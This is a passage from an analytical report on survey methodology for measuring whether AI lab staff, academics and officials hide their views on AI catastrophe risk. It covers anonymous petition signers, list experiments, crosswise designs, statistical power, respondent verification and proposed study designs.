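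Trask's own count of signers was slightly higher, at 546 for Anthropic, 350 for OpenAI and 199 for Google, because he searched the website for company names while people were still signing. The share of Google staff who signed is well below 1.9%, because the signers include people outside DeepMind, such as a security chief at Google Cloud, and Google employs many times more people than DeepMind.

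Anthropic staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI staff, but a larger share of Anthropic's signers withheld their names. Google had the smallest share of staff sign, and 35% of its signers were anonymous, against 18% at OpenAI. That difference is too large to put down to chance, but there is no simple relationship between a lab's signing rate and its share of anonymous signers. Thezvi also notes that far more than 4% of the best-known people at the labs signed, so the named signers are probably more senior than the staff in general. A chief scientist is hard to replace and has less to fear from signing than a new engineer.

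Google's staff may have signed anonymously more often because they had more to lose, but that explanation doesn't fit Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement, and mentions no endorsement from Google. Many of DeepMind's London staff had also signed the non-disparagement agreement described earlier. On the day the statement came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for filling their talk with "doom", yet only 18% of Meta's signers were anonymous, the same as at OpenAI. The signature of Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, may have reassured the others, or nervous staff may not have signed at all, leaving a small and confident group of 62.

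A hostile employer did not stop every named signer at Google from criticizing it. Swante Scholz, a Google employee, signed with their full name and wrote beside the signature that they worried their company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophic risks much more likely.

### Who knew who the anonymous signers were

A list like this is of little use unless somebody checks that the signers work where they claim to. The Next Web, Nolan and Notebookcheck reported on the signatures without describing any check. One OpenAI employee is listed as "Roon", their social media name. Roon later wrote that they had signed with their real name but the organisers preferred the nickname. The organisers therefore knew the real name of at least one person whom the list doesn't identify. The 867 "named" signers also include a few whom a stranger couldn't trace.

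If the organisers checked anonymous signers in the same way as named ones, then those signatures were confidential rather than anonymous, in the sense used here. This matters to signers because confirming their employment from a work email address leaves a message on the company's server, and sending a photograph of a staff badge means trusting the organisers to guard or destroy it. The only safe choice for people who didn't trust the organisers was not to sign.

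### What the endorsements did to the cost of signing

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had backed the statement by the end of the first day, The Next Web reported on 28 July. Their support removed much of the risk of signing. Anthropic noted in its endorsement that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An OpenAI engineer who knew this could sign without defying the company.

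Employees could now tell that their employer preferred the answer on the petition, and a clear preferred answer is one of the four conditions for sensitivity bias. Signing might have carried some risk on Monday, but by Wednesday it could earn a little goodwill. This makes the named signatures weaker evidence of hidden beliefs, because an employee who thinks the danger is slight has a reason to sign after seeing the chief executive's name at the top of the list. Not signing also carried little risk, since about nine in ten Anthropic staff hadn't signed and no list of them exists.

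Anthropic's endorsement makes it less likely that its 128 anonymous signers were hiding from their employer, though some may have signed before the company announced its support. Others may have wanted to hide their names from people outside the company. The Next Web describes critics accusing the big labs of lobbying to keep competitors out. O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed by name, complains in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) about people who find an ulterior motive, such as hyping a product, in any call for regulation, and he vouches for the sincerity of the signers he knows. An employee could have signed anonymously to avoid that argument, abuse from strangers, or an awkward question at the next job interview.

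Some signers instead wanted people to see their names. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else sees the problem. Named signatures do this better than anonymous ones.

People kept signing after the first day. Thezvi counted 1,224 signers the next day, Notebookcheck 1,293 on 30 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, 1,324 by 2 August. If the endorsements made signing easier, the 190 people who joined after akrolsmir saved the list might have been more willing to give their names than the early signers at the same company. Anyone could check this with a second saved copy of the list. But the late signers would be different people from the early ones, and probably less committed, so this would still be a comparison of existing statements.

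### Two other staff letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. As AI for Less Suffering summarises it, they asked companies for four commitments: no agreements that forbid criticism over risk, an anonymous way to report concerns, a culture that allows criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who then worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda, at DeepMind, was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

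Two years later 272 OpenAI employees put their names to *Pacing the Frontier*. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had already left OpenAI when they signed the 2024 letter, appear on the new list as Anthropic staff, along with Nanda. OpenAI's anonymous share fell from all four of its current staff in 2024 to 18% of its signers in 2026. This fall does not show how much fear had faded, because the 2024 signers were criticising how their employers treated staff, while the 2026 signers were asking a government for help, in words that their employer had helped to write.

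In February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of AI, employees of Google and OpenAI signed another letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their companies to refuse what the Pentagon wanted. The organisers deleted the data of people who signed anonymously. Deletion makes a confidential signature anonymous, because nobody can leak, sell or be forced to hand over a record that no longer exists. It also prevents anyone from auditing the list afterwards, and signers still have to trust the organisers until they delete the data.

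### Why the anonymous share is not a bound on concealment

The 24% is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the share of worried staff who are hiding their views. It could be too low because some frightened people wouldn't sign even anonymously, or too high because some anonymous signers merely like their privacy.

In each invented lab below, 100 of the 1,000 staff signed the statement, 24 of them anonymously. A person counts as concealing their belief if they would answer falsely when a researcher asked them directly whether they agreed with the statement.

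| Lab | Staff who agree with the statement | What the staff do | Staff concealing their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | All 100 sign. The 24 anonymous signers dislike publicity but tell anyone who asks. | 0 |
| B | 424 | 100 sign. The 24 anonymous signers and the 324 who don't sign would all deny agreeing. | 348 |
| C | 60 | All 60 sign, including the 24 anonymous signers, who are open about it. Another 40 sign by name because their chief executive did. | 40 |

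The list of signatures would look the same in all three labs. In lab A nobody is concealing a belief, because withholding a name from a website is different from stating a false belief. In lab B more than a third of the staff are concealing one. In lab C the only people concealing a view are some of the named signers, who hide that they aren't worried. An anonymous share of 0% would be no more reassuring, because it could come from a lab where people speak freely or from one where people who are afraid don't dare to sign even anonymously.

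The 24% would be a minimum only if every anonymous signer were hiding their view, and a maximum only if nobody hid a view by staying off the list or signing insincerely. The 24% is also a share of signers rather than of all staff, and at Anthropic the 128 anonymous signers are only about 2% of staff. A petition doesn't record disagreement, so the 90% who didn't sign could be opposed, busy, afraid or unaware of it.

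Organisers of a future statement could learn more by randomising who can sign anonymously. Suppose they invite 10,000 lab staff and randomly give half of them a form with an anonymous option and the other half a form without one. In the half with the option, 300 people sign, 70 of them anonymously. In the half without it, 250 sign. About 50 people in each half would therefore sign only if they could do so anonymously, and the other 20 anonymous signers would have signed by name without the option. The organisers would know how many people the fear of being named had kept from signing, but not how many were too worried, or too unconvinced, to sign either form.

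## How many respondents are needed and how to reach them

Recent surveys of AI researchers have obtained usable answers from 4% to 15% of the people they contacted. At those rates, a survey of one AI lab would have several hundred respondents. That is enough to estimate the answer to a direct question precisely, but too few for a list experiment to detect a bias of typical size.

### The variance of each method

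The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error. It shrinks in proportion to the number of respondents, so halving the standard error takes four times as many people. For a direct question:

*variance = S(1 − S) ÷ (n − 1)*

Here *S* is the share of people who say yes and *n* is the number of respondents. Blair and colleagues write the same formula in terms of the true prevalence and the bias. Their example from the first section has 2,000 respondents and an *S* of 60%, so the variance is 0.24 ÷ 1,999 and the standard error is 1.10 percentage points.

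Blair, Coppock and Moor, in *Supplementary Materials for*, their 2020 article, derive the formula for a list experiment that gives each list to half the sample:

*variance = [P(1 − P) + 4V + 4C] ÷ (n − 1)*

*P* is the true prevalence. *V* is the variance in the number of control items people accept on the short list. *C* is the covariance between that number and the sensitive belief, which is positive if believers tend to accept more of the control items. The 4 appears because each list goes to only half the sample, which doubles the variance of each average, and the estimate subtracts one average from the other, which doubles it again.

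In past experiments *V* averaged 0.75 and *C* averaged 0.025. Blair and colleagues estimated *C* from direct answers because nobody can observe true beliefs. At 50% prevalence the bracket comes to 0.25 + 3 + 0.10 = 3.35, and nine-tenths of that comes from people's differing opinions about harmless statements. Dividing by 1,999 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.09 points. Since 3.35 is about 14 times 0.24, a list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to be as precise as a direct question with 2,000.

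The variance of the crosswise model follows from its formula for prevalence, where dividing by 2*p* − 1 magnifies any random error:

*variance = [P(1 − P) + p(1 − p) ÷ (2p − 1)²] ÷ (n − 1)*

*P* is again the prevalence and *p* is the probability that the harmless statement is true. If the statement is that the respondent's mother was born between January and March, *p* is 0.25 and the second term is 0.75. If the statement covers only January and February, that term falls to 0.31 and the estimate becomes more precise. But an answer of "different" would then raise a manager's estimate of the probability that an engineer holds the belief from 30% to 68%, compared with 56% for the three-month statement.

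The table applies the formulas to a belief that 30% of people hold, assuming that everyone follows the instructions and that those asked directly answer honestly. The last column is for a double list, described below.

| Respondents | Direct question | Crosswise model | List experiment | Double list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 points | 6.9 | 12.9 | 9.1 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
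| 2,000 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

The error figures for the list experiment are slightly too low, because Blair and colleagues' formula measures error around the prevalence among the respondents themselves and leaves out the chance that they differ from the wider group. Accounting for that would raise the figure for 500 people from 8.1 to 8.4 points.

### How large a bias a survey can detect

A list experiment's standard error of 5.8 points might be tolerable for estimating prevalence, but it is much less adequate for showing concealment, which requires estimating the difference between the list and direct-question results. Researchers conventionally want at least an 80% chance that a real difference will be statistically significant, so the difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error.

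Blair and colleagues put the threshold at 16 points for 1,000 respondents. The rule of 2.8 gives 17, which is close enough, so the next table applies the rule at 30% prevalence. For the list and the crosswise model, everyone also answers the direct question. In the random-attribution design, half the sample answers anonymously and the other half by name.

| Respondents | Anonymous against attributed | Crosswise against direct | List against direct |
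|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18 points | 21 | 37 |
| 500 | 11 | 14 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| 2,000 | 6 | 7 | 12 |

Past list experiments suggest a bias of up to about 10 points for most groups of professionals. A list experiment with 1,000 lab staff would usually miss a bias of that size, so a null result would be only weak evidence that there was none. Random attribution could detect a bias of that size, but it measures only the part that comes from publishing names.

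A list can estimate prevalence more accurately than a direct question even when it can't prove that a bias exists. According to *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, the list estimate will typically be closer to the truth if the bias exceeds 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents, or 3.9 points with 2,000. If the expected bias is 8 points, someone could reasonably use a list to get the best estimate of prevalence, but not to show that staff are hiding their views.

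Comparing two groups takes even more people. Blair and colleagues found that a list experiment with 2,000 respondents reliably detects a difference in prevalence between two groups only if it exceeds 20 percentage points. With 3,000 respondents, the difference must still be at least 18 points. A lab's safety team and product teams might well differ by that much, but no safety team has 1,000 people to survey.

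### Making the estimates more precise

A double list, in which every respondent sees the sensitive item on one of two lists, halves the variance, as doubling the sample would.

The double list helps less if the aim is to measure bias, because everyone reads the AI statement in a list, which may affect how they answer a direct question afterwards. Researchers could instead ask a separate random group the direct question. With 300 of 1,000 people in that group and 700 answering the double list, the smallest bias they could reliably detect is about 15 or 16 points, hardly better than the 17 for an ordinary list.

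Blair and colleagues report that better control items can reduce the variance by 40% to 55%. But many past researchers had already followed the same advice on choosing control items, so the average *V* of 0.75 probably reflects some of this gain. Reducing *V* further would also make individual answers easier to infer.

Researchers can also combine the list with direct answers. They ask everyone directly, count those who say yes as believers, and use the list only to estimate how many of the others hold the belief. This cut the variance by 12% to 50% in Blair and colleagues' applications. The method assumes that nobody falsely claims the belief. On the hypothetical safety team from earlier, where 90% accept the 10% statement but only 50% believe it, the combined estimate would be at least 90%. Researchers should use the method only with groups in which people may hide the belief but almost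 certainly don't falsely claim it.

The largest gain that Blair and colleagues list, an 88% cut, came from adding official vote totals to the list answers about the Mississippi amendment. This isn't possible for beliefs about AI.

Surveying most of a small group helps the direct question far more than the crosswise or list methods. Suppose 200 people in a department of 250 respond, and the 50 who don't are similar to them. The standard error of the direct question falls from 3.2 to 1.5 points, because only 50 answers are missing. The crosswise figure falls only from 6.9 to 6.3, and the list figure stays at about 13. Even if all 250 took part, the list estimate would still depend on who happened to get which list, and the crosswise estimate on how many of their mothers were born in the first three months of the year.

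Careless answers also reduce precision. If a fifth of 500 respondents answer the crosswise question at random and researchers correct for this with an anchor question, the standard error rises from 4.4 to about 5.9 points. That is about the same as the double list's 5.8, though careless answers would harm the double list too.

### How many people there are to ask

The LinkedIn staff counts given earlier depend on what people write in their profiles. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a less reliable source, put Anthropic at roughly 5,000 staff in June, which is consistent with the LinkedIn count.

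No survey of lab staff has a published response rate to plan around. Nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, but signing a statement that one's employer endorses is easier than answering awkward questions. Among academics, O’Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6% and a similar survey by Bao and colleagues had 8%. If lab staff respond at 8%, the numbers look like this:

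| Lab | Staff on LinkedIn | Respondents at 8% | Detectable gap, anonymous against attributed | Detectable bias, crosswise | Detectable bias, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 445 | 12 points | 14 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 838 | 9 | 10 | 18 |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 818 | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| All three | 26,259 | 2,101 | 6 | 7 | 11 |

Combining the labs gives reasonable figures, but it averages over employers whose staff may be under opposite pressures. Many of these employees work in sales, finance or recruitment. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, Karl Koch estimates that a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to the work to notice the most serious problems. If there are 3,000 such people and 8% respond, the survey will get 240 answers. Random attribution could then detect a gap of 17 points, the crosswise model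 a bias of 20 points and a list experiment a bias of 34 points.

There are far more academics. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 different authors on AI papers posted to arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. This is a rough upper estimate of the number of academics in the field, because some of these authors work in industry and others only apply AI in other sciences. The 4,260 responses they analysed would have been enough to detect a bias of about 8 points with a list experiment, or about 5 points with the crosswise model. With the same share of usable answers, a new study would need to send about 23,000 invitations to get 1,000 respondents. Inviting every author of each paper, rather than only the corresponding author as Bao and colleagues had done, seems to have made little difference to the response rate.

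Nobody seems to have counted the officials who work on AI, so researchers can't tell what share of them a survey has reached. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security respondents, several of them retired. With a sample that size, the standard error is 4 percentage points for a direct question, 9 for the crosswise model and 17 for a list experiment. A list experiment estimate of 30% would be consistent with almost any prevalence between zero and two-thirds. For a group this small, the realistic choice is to ask directly, with as much anonymity as researchers can arrange.

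### Proving that respondents work at a lab

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that supports AI employees who want to raise concerns. Its 2026 survey is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey has a five-minute core and an optional ten-minute extension. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and has promised a report. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

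The survey covers what stops people from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they know about. It can therefore show whether staff expect to be harmed by speaking candidly, one of the four conditions for sensitivity bias, but not how many of them think a catastrophe is likely.

AIWI's precautions are stricter than those of most academic surveys. It says it records no IP addresses and uses no cookies. It advises people to use a personal device on a private network, and gives anyone who opens the page at work a code to scan. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about which company employs them. If they leave contact details, AIWI stores these separately from their answers.

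This makes it difficult to know whether respondents work at a lab. A work email address would be good evidence, but few people want to use one for a survey about whistleblowing. AIWI instead considers how people reached the survey, asks questions about the industry that only insiders are likely to get right, and checks for contradictory answers afterwards. A former employee or a well-informed journalist could pass all of these checks. AIWI also says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion", although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page. The first phrase may refer only to harmless details such as timing, but a wary engineer could notice the contradiction and decide not to take the survey.

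For an earlier survey, AIWI sent a separate link for each company through its own contacts, and later added a public call for responses. The company links give some assurance that respondents work where they say they do, as long as people don't pass the links on. They also reveal a respondent's employer, even if the respondent skips the question about it.

A few impostors can distort a result. If 25 of 500 respondents are outside campaigners who all accept the 10% statement, a true figure of 30% will be measured as 33.5%. Impostors are harder to spot when individual answers are hidden, because researchers can't look for suspicious patterns in what people said about AI risk.

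Researchers can verify employment without linking respondents' identities to their answers. The simplest way is for someone at a conference to check staff badges and let each employee draw a sealed envelope containing a single-use code. The checker knows who took part but not which code they drew, and the survey team sees only the codes.

A blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s, does the same online. The respondent's device generates a random number, scrambles it and sends it to a checker along with proof of employment. The checker signs the scrambled number. The device then unscrambles it, leaving a valid signature on a number the checker has never seen. The survey accepts each signed number once, so nobody can answer twice.

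Both systems leave a record that someone wanted to take part, and timing can link that person to their answers. If only one person gets a code on Tuesday morning and only one response arrives that afternoon, the response is easy to trace. Organisers can avoid this by issuing all the codes before they open the survey. They should also keep the checker independent of the survey team, since the two could otherwise match their records.

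### Small groups and published tables

A few background questions can identify a person even without a name. Suppose a survey asks about employer (six options), type of work (ten), seniority (five) and length of service (four). That makes 1,200 possible combinations, so 2,000 respondents would average fewer than two per combination. A manager who obtained the data could probably pick out many of the people on a small team.

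Publishing only group totals helps protect respondents, but readers can work out individual answers by combining tables. If one table shows that 60 of a lab's 200 respondents accept the 10% statement, and another shows that 52 of the 192 outside the interpretability team do, readers can subtract to find that all eight respondents on that team accept it.

Researchers usually don't publish figures for groups smaller than a minimum size, such as ten people. They also need to apply that rule to any group whose figures readers could work out by subtraction. If nobody in a group disagrees with a statement, as with the safety researchers in Field's survey, publishing that result reveals that no individual member disagreed, however large the group. Randomized response and the crosswise model protect people in such cases, but they make estimates for small teams too imprecise to be useful. With 40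 people, the crosswise standard error is about 16 percentage points.

The safest course is to ask respondents only for the details the analysis needs. To compare safety staff with product staff, a single question about which group they belong to is enough, and the survey can leave out seniority and length of service.

### Contracts and whistleblower laws

Staff may worry that answering a survey would breach their contracts. The main example in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) is Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The company backed down after press coverage, and The Information reports that it has since dropped the policy.

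In a more recent case, described in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026), OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, which the researchers dispute. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch founded AIWI, so he is not a neutral source, and the public record doesn't settle who is right. Even so, other employees may well conclude that any contact with an outside safety group, including answering its survey, is dangerous.

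Whistleblower laws probably give AI staff little protection when they answer a survey. Sayidali and colleagues point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, while many of the risks that worry AI staff aren't illegal. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency at frontier AI companies, add protections for AI workers who report breaches or dangers, typically to a manager or regulator. Workers who tell a researcher that they put the chance of catastrophe at 20% are giving an opinion, which these laws probably wouldn't treat as a report.

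Questionnaire design can reduce the legal risk. Respondents can give a probability without disclosing confidential information, but they might disclose some in explaining it, for example by mentioning an unreleased model. Researchers should therefore leave out open text boxes. They should also get a lawyer's opinion on whether answering would breach typical contracts, and publish it with the invitation.

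The organisers can face legal threats too. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an AI company that Koch declined to name sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Researchers who expect legal threats should avoid collecting anything that a court could order them to hand over.

Who runs the survey affects the answers as well as the risk. Afrobarometer, a large African survey, ends its interviews by asking people who they think sent the interviewer. Blair and colleagues' supplement shows that some name the government and others a university, a political party or a private company, and that the mix varies greatly between countries. A lab survey could end with the same question. Employees who want to please the organiser would answer differently if they thought it was management than if they knew it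 campaigned for AI regulation. AIWI tries to prevent this by promising not to compare or rank companies, so that nobody can help or harm their employer by how they answer.

### People who refuse to take part

Indirect methods can protect only people who answer. Blair and colleagues note that on taboo subjects, responding at all can be sensitive, and the bias then appears as missing answers.

In a hypothetical lab, 3,000 of 10,000 staff hold the belief. If 12% of believers and 6% of non-believers take part, the survey will have 360 believers among 780 respondents, or 46%. A direct question, a list and the crosswise model would all centre on 46% rather than the true 30%, even if every respondent answered honestly and attentively. Inviting 100,000 people instead would make the estimates more precise, but they would still centre on 46%. If believers were the more reluctant group, every method's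 estimate would be too low by a similar amount.

Researchers can learn almost nothing about a whole group from a survey with a low response rate unless they make assumptions about the people who didn't answer. If 8% respond and 30% of them hold the belief, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.4%, if no one else holds it, to 94.4%, if everyone else does. With a 60% response rate, the range is 18% to 58%. Those extremes are unlikely, but they show why 180 answers from 300 randomly chosen employees may be more informative than 2,000 from an open link. In the 2012 survey of academic psychologists about their own research practices, 36% responded, so professionals will sometimes answer sensitive questions at higher rates than AI researchers have.

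Koch reported that in AIWI's earlier survey, none of the respondents was confident that the government would understand or act on their concerns, and more than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. A unanimous result from a small sample doesn't show that all staff agree. If 86% of all staff hold a view, 20 respondents will all hold it about one time in twenty. AIWI also recruited partly through its own network, which probably has a larger share of people with something to report than lab staff as a whole.

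Researchers can look for signs of this bias by comparing respondents with what is publicly known about the workforce, such as the shares in research, engineering and sales. They can then give more weight to under-represented groups. Weighting can't correct for differences within those groups, such as anxious engineers being less likely to respond than relaxed ones. The survey's language can also exclude people. O'Donovan and colleagues offered their survey only in English, and just 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

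Reminders provide another check. O'Donovan and colleagues sent two after their first invitation. If people who respond only after the second reminder are less worried than those who reply on the first day, people who never reply may be less worried still. Organisers of an anonymous survey don't know who has answered, so they have to remind everyone. They can still record which wave each response arrived in if the waves are large enough to hide individuals. The comparison is least informative about the people who matter most here, such as engineers who fear losing their jobs and will not take part however many reminders they get.

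## What a study of lab staff, academics or officials could show

Lab staff, academics and officials differ in number and in what they risk by answering honestly, so each group needs its own study. In each design below, the researchers register one main comparison, publishing it before they collect any answers, so they can't pick the most striking result afterwards.

### Lab staff

Researchers could invite 13,000 staff at three AI companies. If 8% respond, about 1,040 take part. Participants agree at the start that they may have to answer under their own names, and they prove where they work with a single-use code. A random half then get an anonymous form, and the rest get a form whose answers the researchers will publish with their names.

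Respondents estimate the chance that, before 2100, advanced AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people. They tick one of four bands: under 1%, 1% to just under 10%, 10% to just under 50%, or 50% and over. The registered analysis compares the share on each form who tick either of the top two bands, which amounts to accepting the 10% statement. The lowest and highest bands help to show exaggeration in either direction.

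Both forms include the false statement that AI has already killed 10 million people, to measure careless answering. They also include a forecast that people will walk on Mars by 2040, which staff have no reason to hide their views about. On a separate unsigned sheet, everyone predicts how the anonymous group will answer the catastrophe and Mars questions.

With about 500 answers on each form, the study can reliably detect a gap of 8 points or more. Adding a confidential form would raise this minimum to 10 points, so the researchers leave it out. They also register in advance a plan to analyze safety staff separately from everyone else, because the two groups may misreport in opposite directions. If 200 respondents work on safety, the smallest detectable gap in that group is 18 points.

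The crosswise model is arguably a better choice than random attribution, which can't detect concealment by staff who distrust even the anonymous form and excludes those who would never agree to be named. A crosswise survey avoids both problems. With 1,000 respondents, a fifth of them answering at random, it could detect a bias of about 12 points. Random attribution is the better choice if pilot interviews show that staff trust the anonymous form, because its errors are easier to measure.

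### Academics

There are enough academics for a crosswise study with 3,000 respondents. It would take about 91,000 invitations at the response rate O'Donovan and colleagues got from people in universities and research organisations.

Every respondent answers three crosswise questions, each of which pairs a sensitive statement with a different person's birthday. The sensitive statements are the 10% statement, the same statement with a 1% threshold, and a false statement that serves as an anchor. Respondents later answer the 10% and 1% statements directly. The registered comparison is between the corrected crosswise estimate and the direct estimate for the 10% statement. If a fifth of respondents answer at random, the smallest detectable gap is about 7 percentage points.

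A list experiment of the same size could detect a gap of about 10 points. The researchers would also need a second list, about Mars, to measure the method's own error, and subtracting that error would raise the smallest detectable gap to about 14 points.

The researchers also register a plan to analyze academics with and without permanent posts separately, because those without depend more on referees and hiring committees. In Michael and colleagues' survey of language researchers, 41% were faculty or senior managers. If 41% of the 3,000 have permanent posts, the study could detect a gap of about 11 points among them and 9 among the rest.

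The best argument for a list experiment is that it has mostly avoided the crosswise model's false positives on traits that nobody has. Correcting for random answers doesn't make anyone more candid, and Jerke, Johann and colleagues tried both methods on academics and advised against relying on either. The researchers should therefore also ask about something that academics probably do under-report, such as having an AI system write a peer review for a journal that forbids it. If the crosswise estimate for that question is no higher than the direct one, the method probably isn't drawing out concealed answers, and its result on AI risk would mean little.

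### Officials

There are too few officials for either design, and their answers vary widely. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the survey of 111 practitioners, whose answers the institute kept confidential. One in four put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10% or more. The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. An interviewer could ask respondents what they mean by such figures.

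The study would interview 100 serving officials, using the institute's wording to keep the answers comparable. Field and colleagues invited 182 AI researchers to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, and 25 agreed. At that rate, 100 interviews would take about 730 invitations. Field and colleagues also let people skip questions and review their quotes before publication, which would matter to officials.

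Researchers would ask each official in confidence for a probability and compare it with what the official says on the record. They would interview everyone again later, including those who have since left government.

| On the record, in office | In confidence, in office | In confidence, after leaving | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the 10% statement | Accepts | Accepts | The official was concealing the belief |
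| Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | The official changed their mind, or hid the belief from the interviewer too |
| Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | The official was claiming a belief they didn't hold |

The best-known comparisons of this kind come from drug policy. *Post-retirement enlightenment syndrome* (McLauchlan, Kelaita et al., 2023) describes politicians and police chiefs who supported reform only after leaving office. Aleksander Kwaśniewski backed restrictive drug laws as president of Poland and later publicly favoured reform. Other officials expressed sympathy for legalisation or decriminalisation in private, but not when they were being recorded.

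In HuffPost UK's *Drugs Policy*, the former minister Bob Ainsworth defends waiting to speak out by saying, "You cannot do that kind of job and be a free spirit." The head of the White House drug policy office had a legal duty to oppose legalising cannabis. Michael Botticelli, who once held the post, told HuffPost that this forced the office into a position it might not agree with. Statements officials make as part of the job are poor evidence of what they believe, which is another reason to ask them about the chance of a catastrophe rather than about policy.

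These cases show that officials' stated views can change when they leave, but not why. McLauchlan and colleagues suggest that some became free to speak and others changed their minds, perhaps because of what they saw in office or because public opinion had moved. Bob Carr, a former premier of New South Wales, called for de facto decriminalisation after leaving state politics and held to that view when he returned to federal politics, so the constraints of office can't fully explain his earlier position. McLauchlan and colleagues found no systematic study of such changes and no case of anyone turning against reform after retiring, though they note that the advocates who use the label may be looking only for converts to their own side.

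The study would need to compare officials who leave government with officials who stay, because beliefs about AI change quickly. Many respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey had revised their predictions within the previous few months, according to its lead author. Suppose 30 of the 100 officials have left by the second interview, and 7 of the 70 who stayed (10%) have moved from rejecting the 10% statement to accepting it. At least nine of the 30 who left (30%) would have to do the same for the difference to be statistically significant. The study would reliably detect only gaps of nearly 30 points or more, so it would be useful mainly for what officials say about their reasons.

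In the United States, the best time for the first round would be 2028, because most political appointees will leave when the president's term ends in January 2029, whatever they think about AI. Officials who resign at other times may do so because they have become alarmed about AI. However, the officials who stay after January 2029 would have new superiors, who may prefer a different answer.

A random attribution study of 100 officials could detect a gap of about 26 points and would take weeks instead of years. It would be the better design if enough serving officials agreed to publish personal estimates under their own names, but probably few would.

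### When the indirect estimate is higher

Suppose 22% of academics accept the 10% statement when asked directly, and the uncorrected crosswise estimate is 30%. The gap could arise because about a quarter of believers denied their view when asked directly, or because about three in ten respondents answered the crosswise question at random.

The 1% statement helps to separate careless answers from hidden worry. If 70% accept it when asked directly, the same careless respondents would lower the indirect estimate to about 64%, while people who hide their worry would leave it at 70% or raise it. A second list about Mars is a better check for a list experiment, because adding a statement to a list can by itself inflate the estimate.

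Missing answers can also create the gap if believers are more likely than others to skip the direct question. Researchers can check for this by recalculating the crosswise estimate using only the people who answered the direct question.

### When the indirect estimate is lower

If 40% agree with the statement when asked directly and the indirect estimate is 30%, some people may be claiming a worry they don't feel. Random answers can't explain the gap, because they would raise an estimate of 30%. But the indirect estimate could be too low for other reasons. Long lists have led people in Russia to report lower counts, and some crosswise respondents may always choose "same" because it seems safer. The extended crosswise model would detect that habit.

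The researchers can also calculate the indirect estimate for only the people who said yes when asked directly. If all of these people meant it, the estimate should be 100%. If it is 75%, a quarter of them seem to have claimed the belief falsely. The researchers then do the same for the Mars forecast, which nobody has a reason to fake. If that estimate is also 75%, the method is at fault.

### When the two estimates match

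If direct and indirect questions produce matching estimates, respondents may be candid, but they may also distrust both methods, or the study may be too small to detect a difference. With 3,000 academics, a bias of 4 percentage points would usually go unnoticed.

Opposite kinds of concealment can also cancel out. Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, simulated a list experiment with 2,000 respondents in two groups. A quarter of each group held the belief. One group was reluctant to admit holding it, and the other was reluctant to admit not holding it. As the second group grew from zero to half the sample, the estimated bias shrank quickly towards zero. Once that group reached about a quarter of the sample, a standard test consistently indicated a violation of the method's assumptions, although everyone had answered the list truthfully.

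Hatz and Randahl suspect that some researchers have wrongly abandoned such studies as failures. They recommend registering the groups in advance, running the tests separately in each, and simply subtracting the averages. Subtraction stayed accurate in the simulation, while an estimate that combined list and direct answers was usually too high.

### When names change the answers

If more people accept the statement anonymously than under their own names, some may be afraid to accept it publicly. But careless anonymous answers, or believers quitting when asked for their names, would also produce a gap. Researchers can use answers to the false statement about 10 million deaths to measure carelessness, and can count how many people quit each form.

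Anonymous respondents may also exaggerate because they want an alarming headline. To test for this, researchers can tell a random half of the anonymous group that journalists will receive their results immediately, and the other half that their results will appear in a methods journal a year later. Both statements have to be true. People who exaggerate for this reason should do so more when they expect press coverage.

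Finally, people may think harder before they sign something. Sending everyone the question a few days early would give both groups time to think, though colleagues might then compare answers.

### When people misjudge their colleagues

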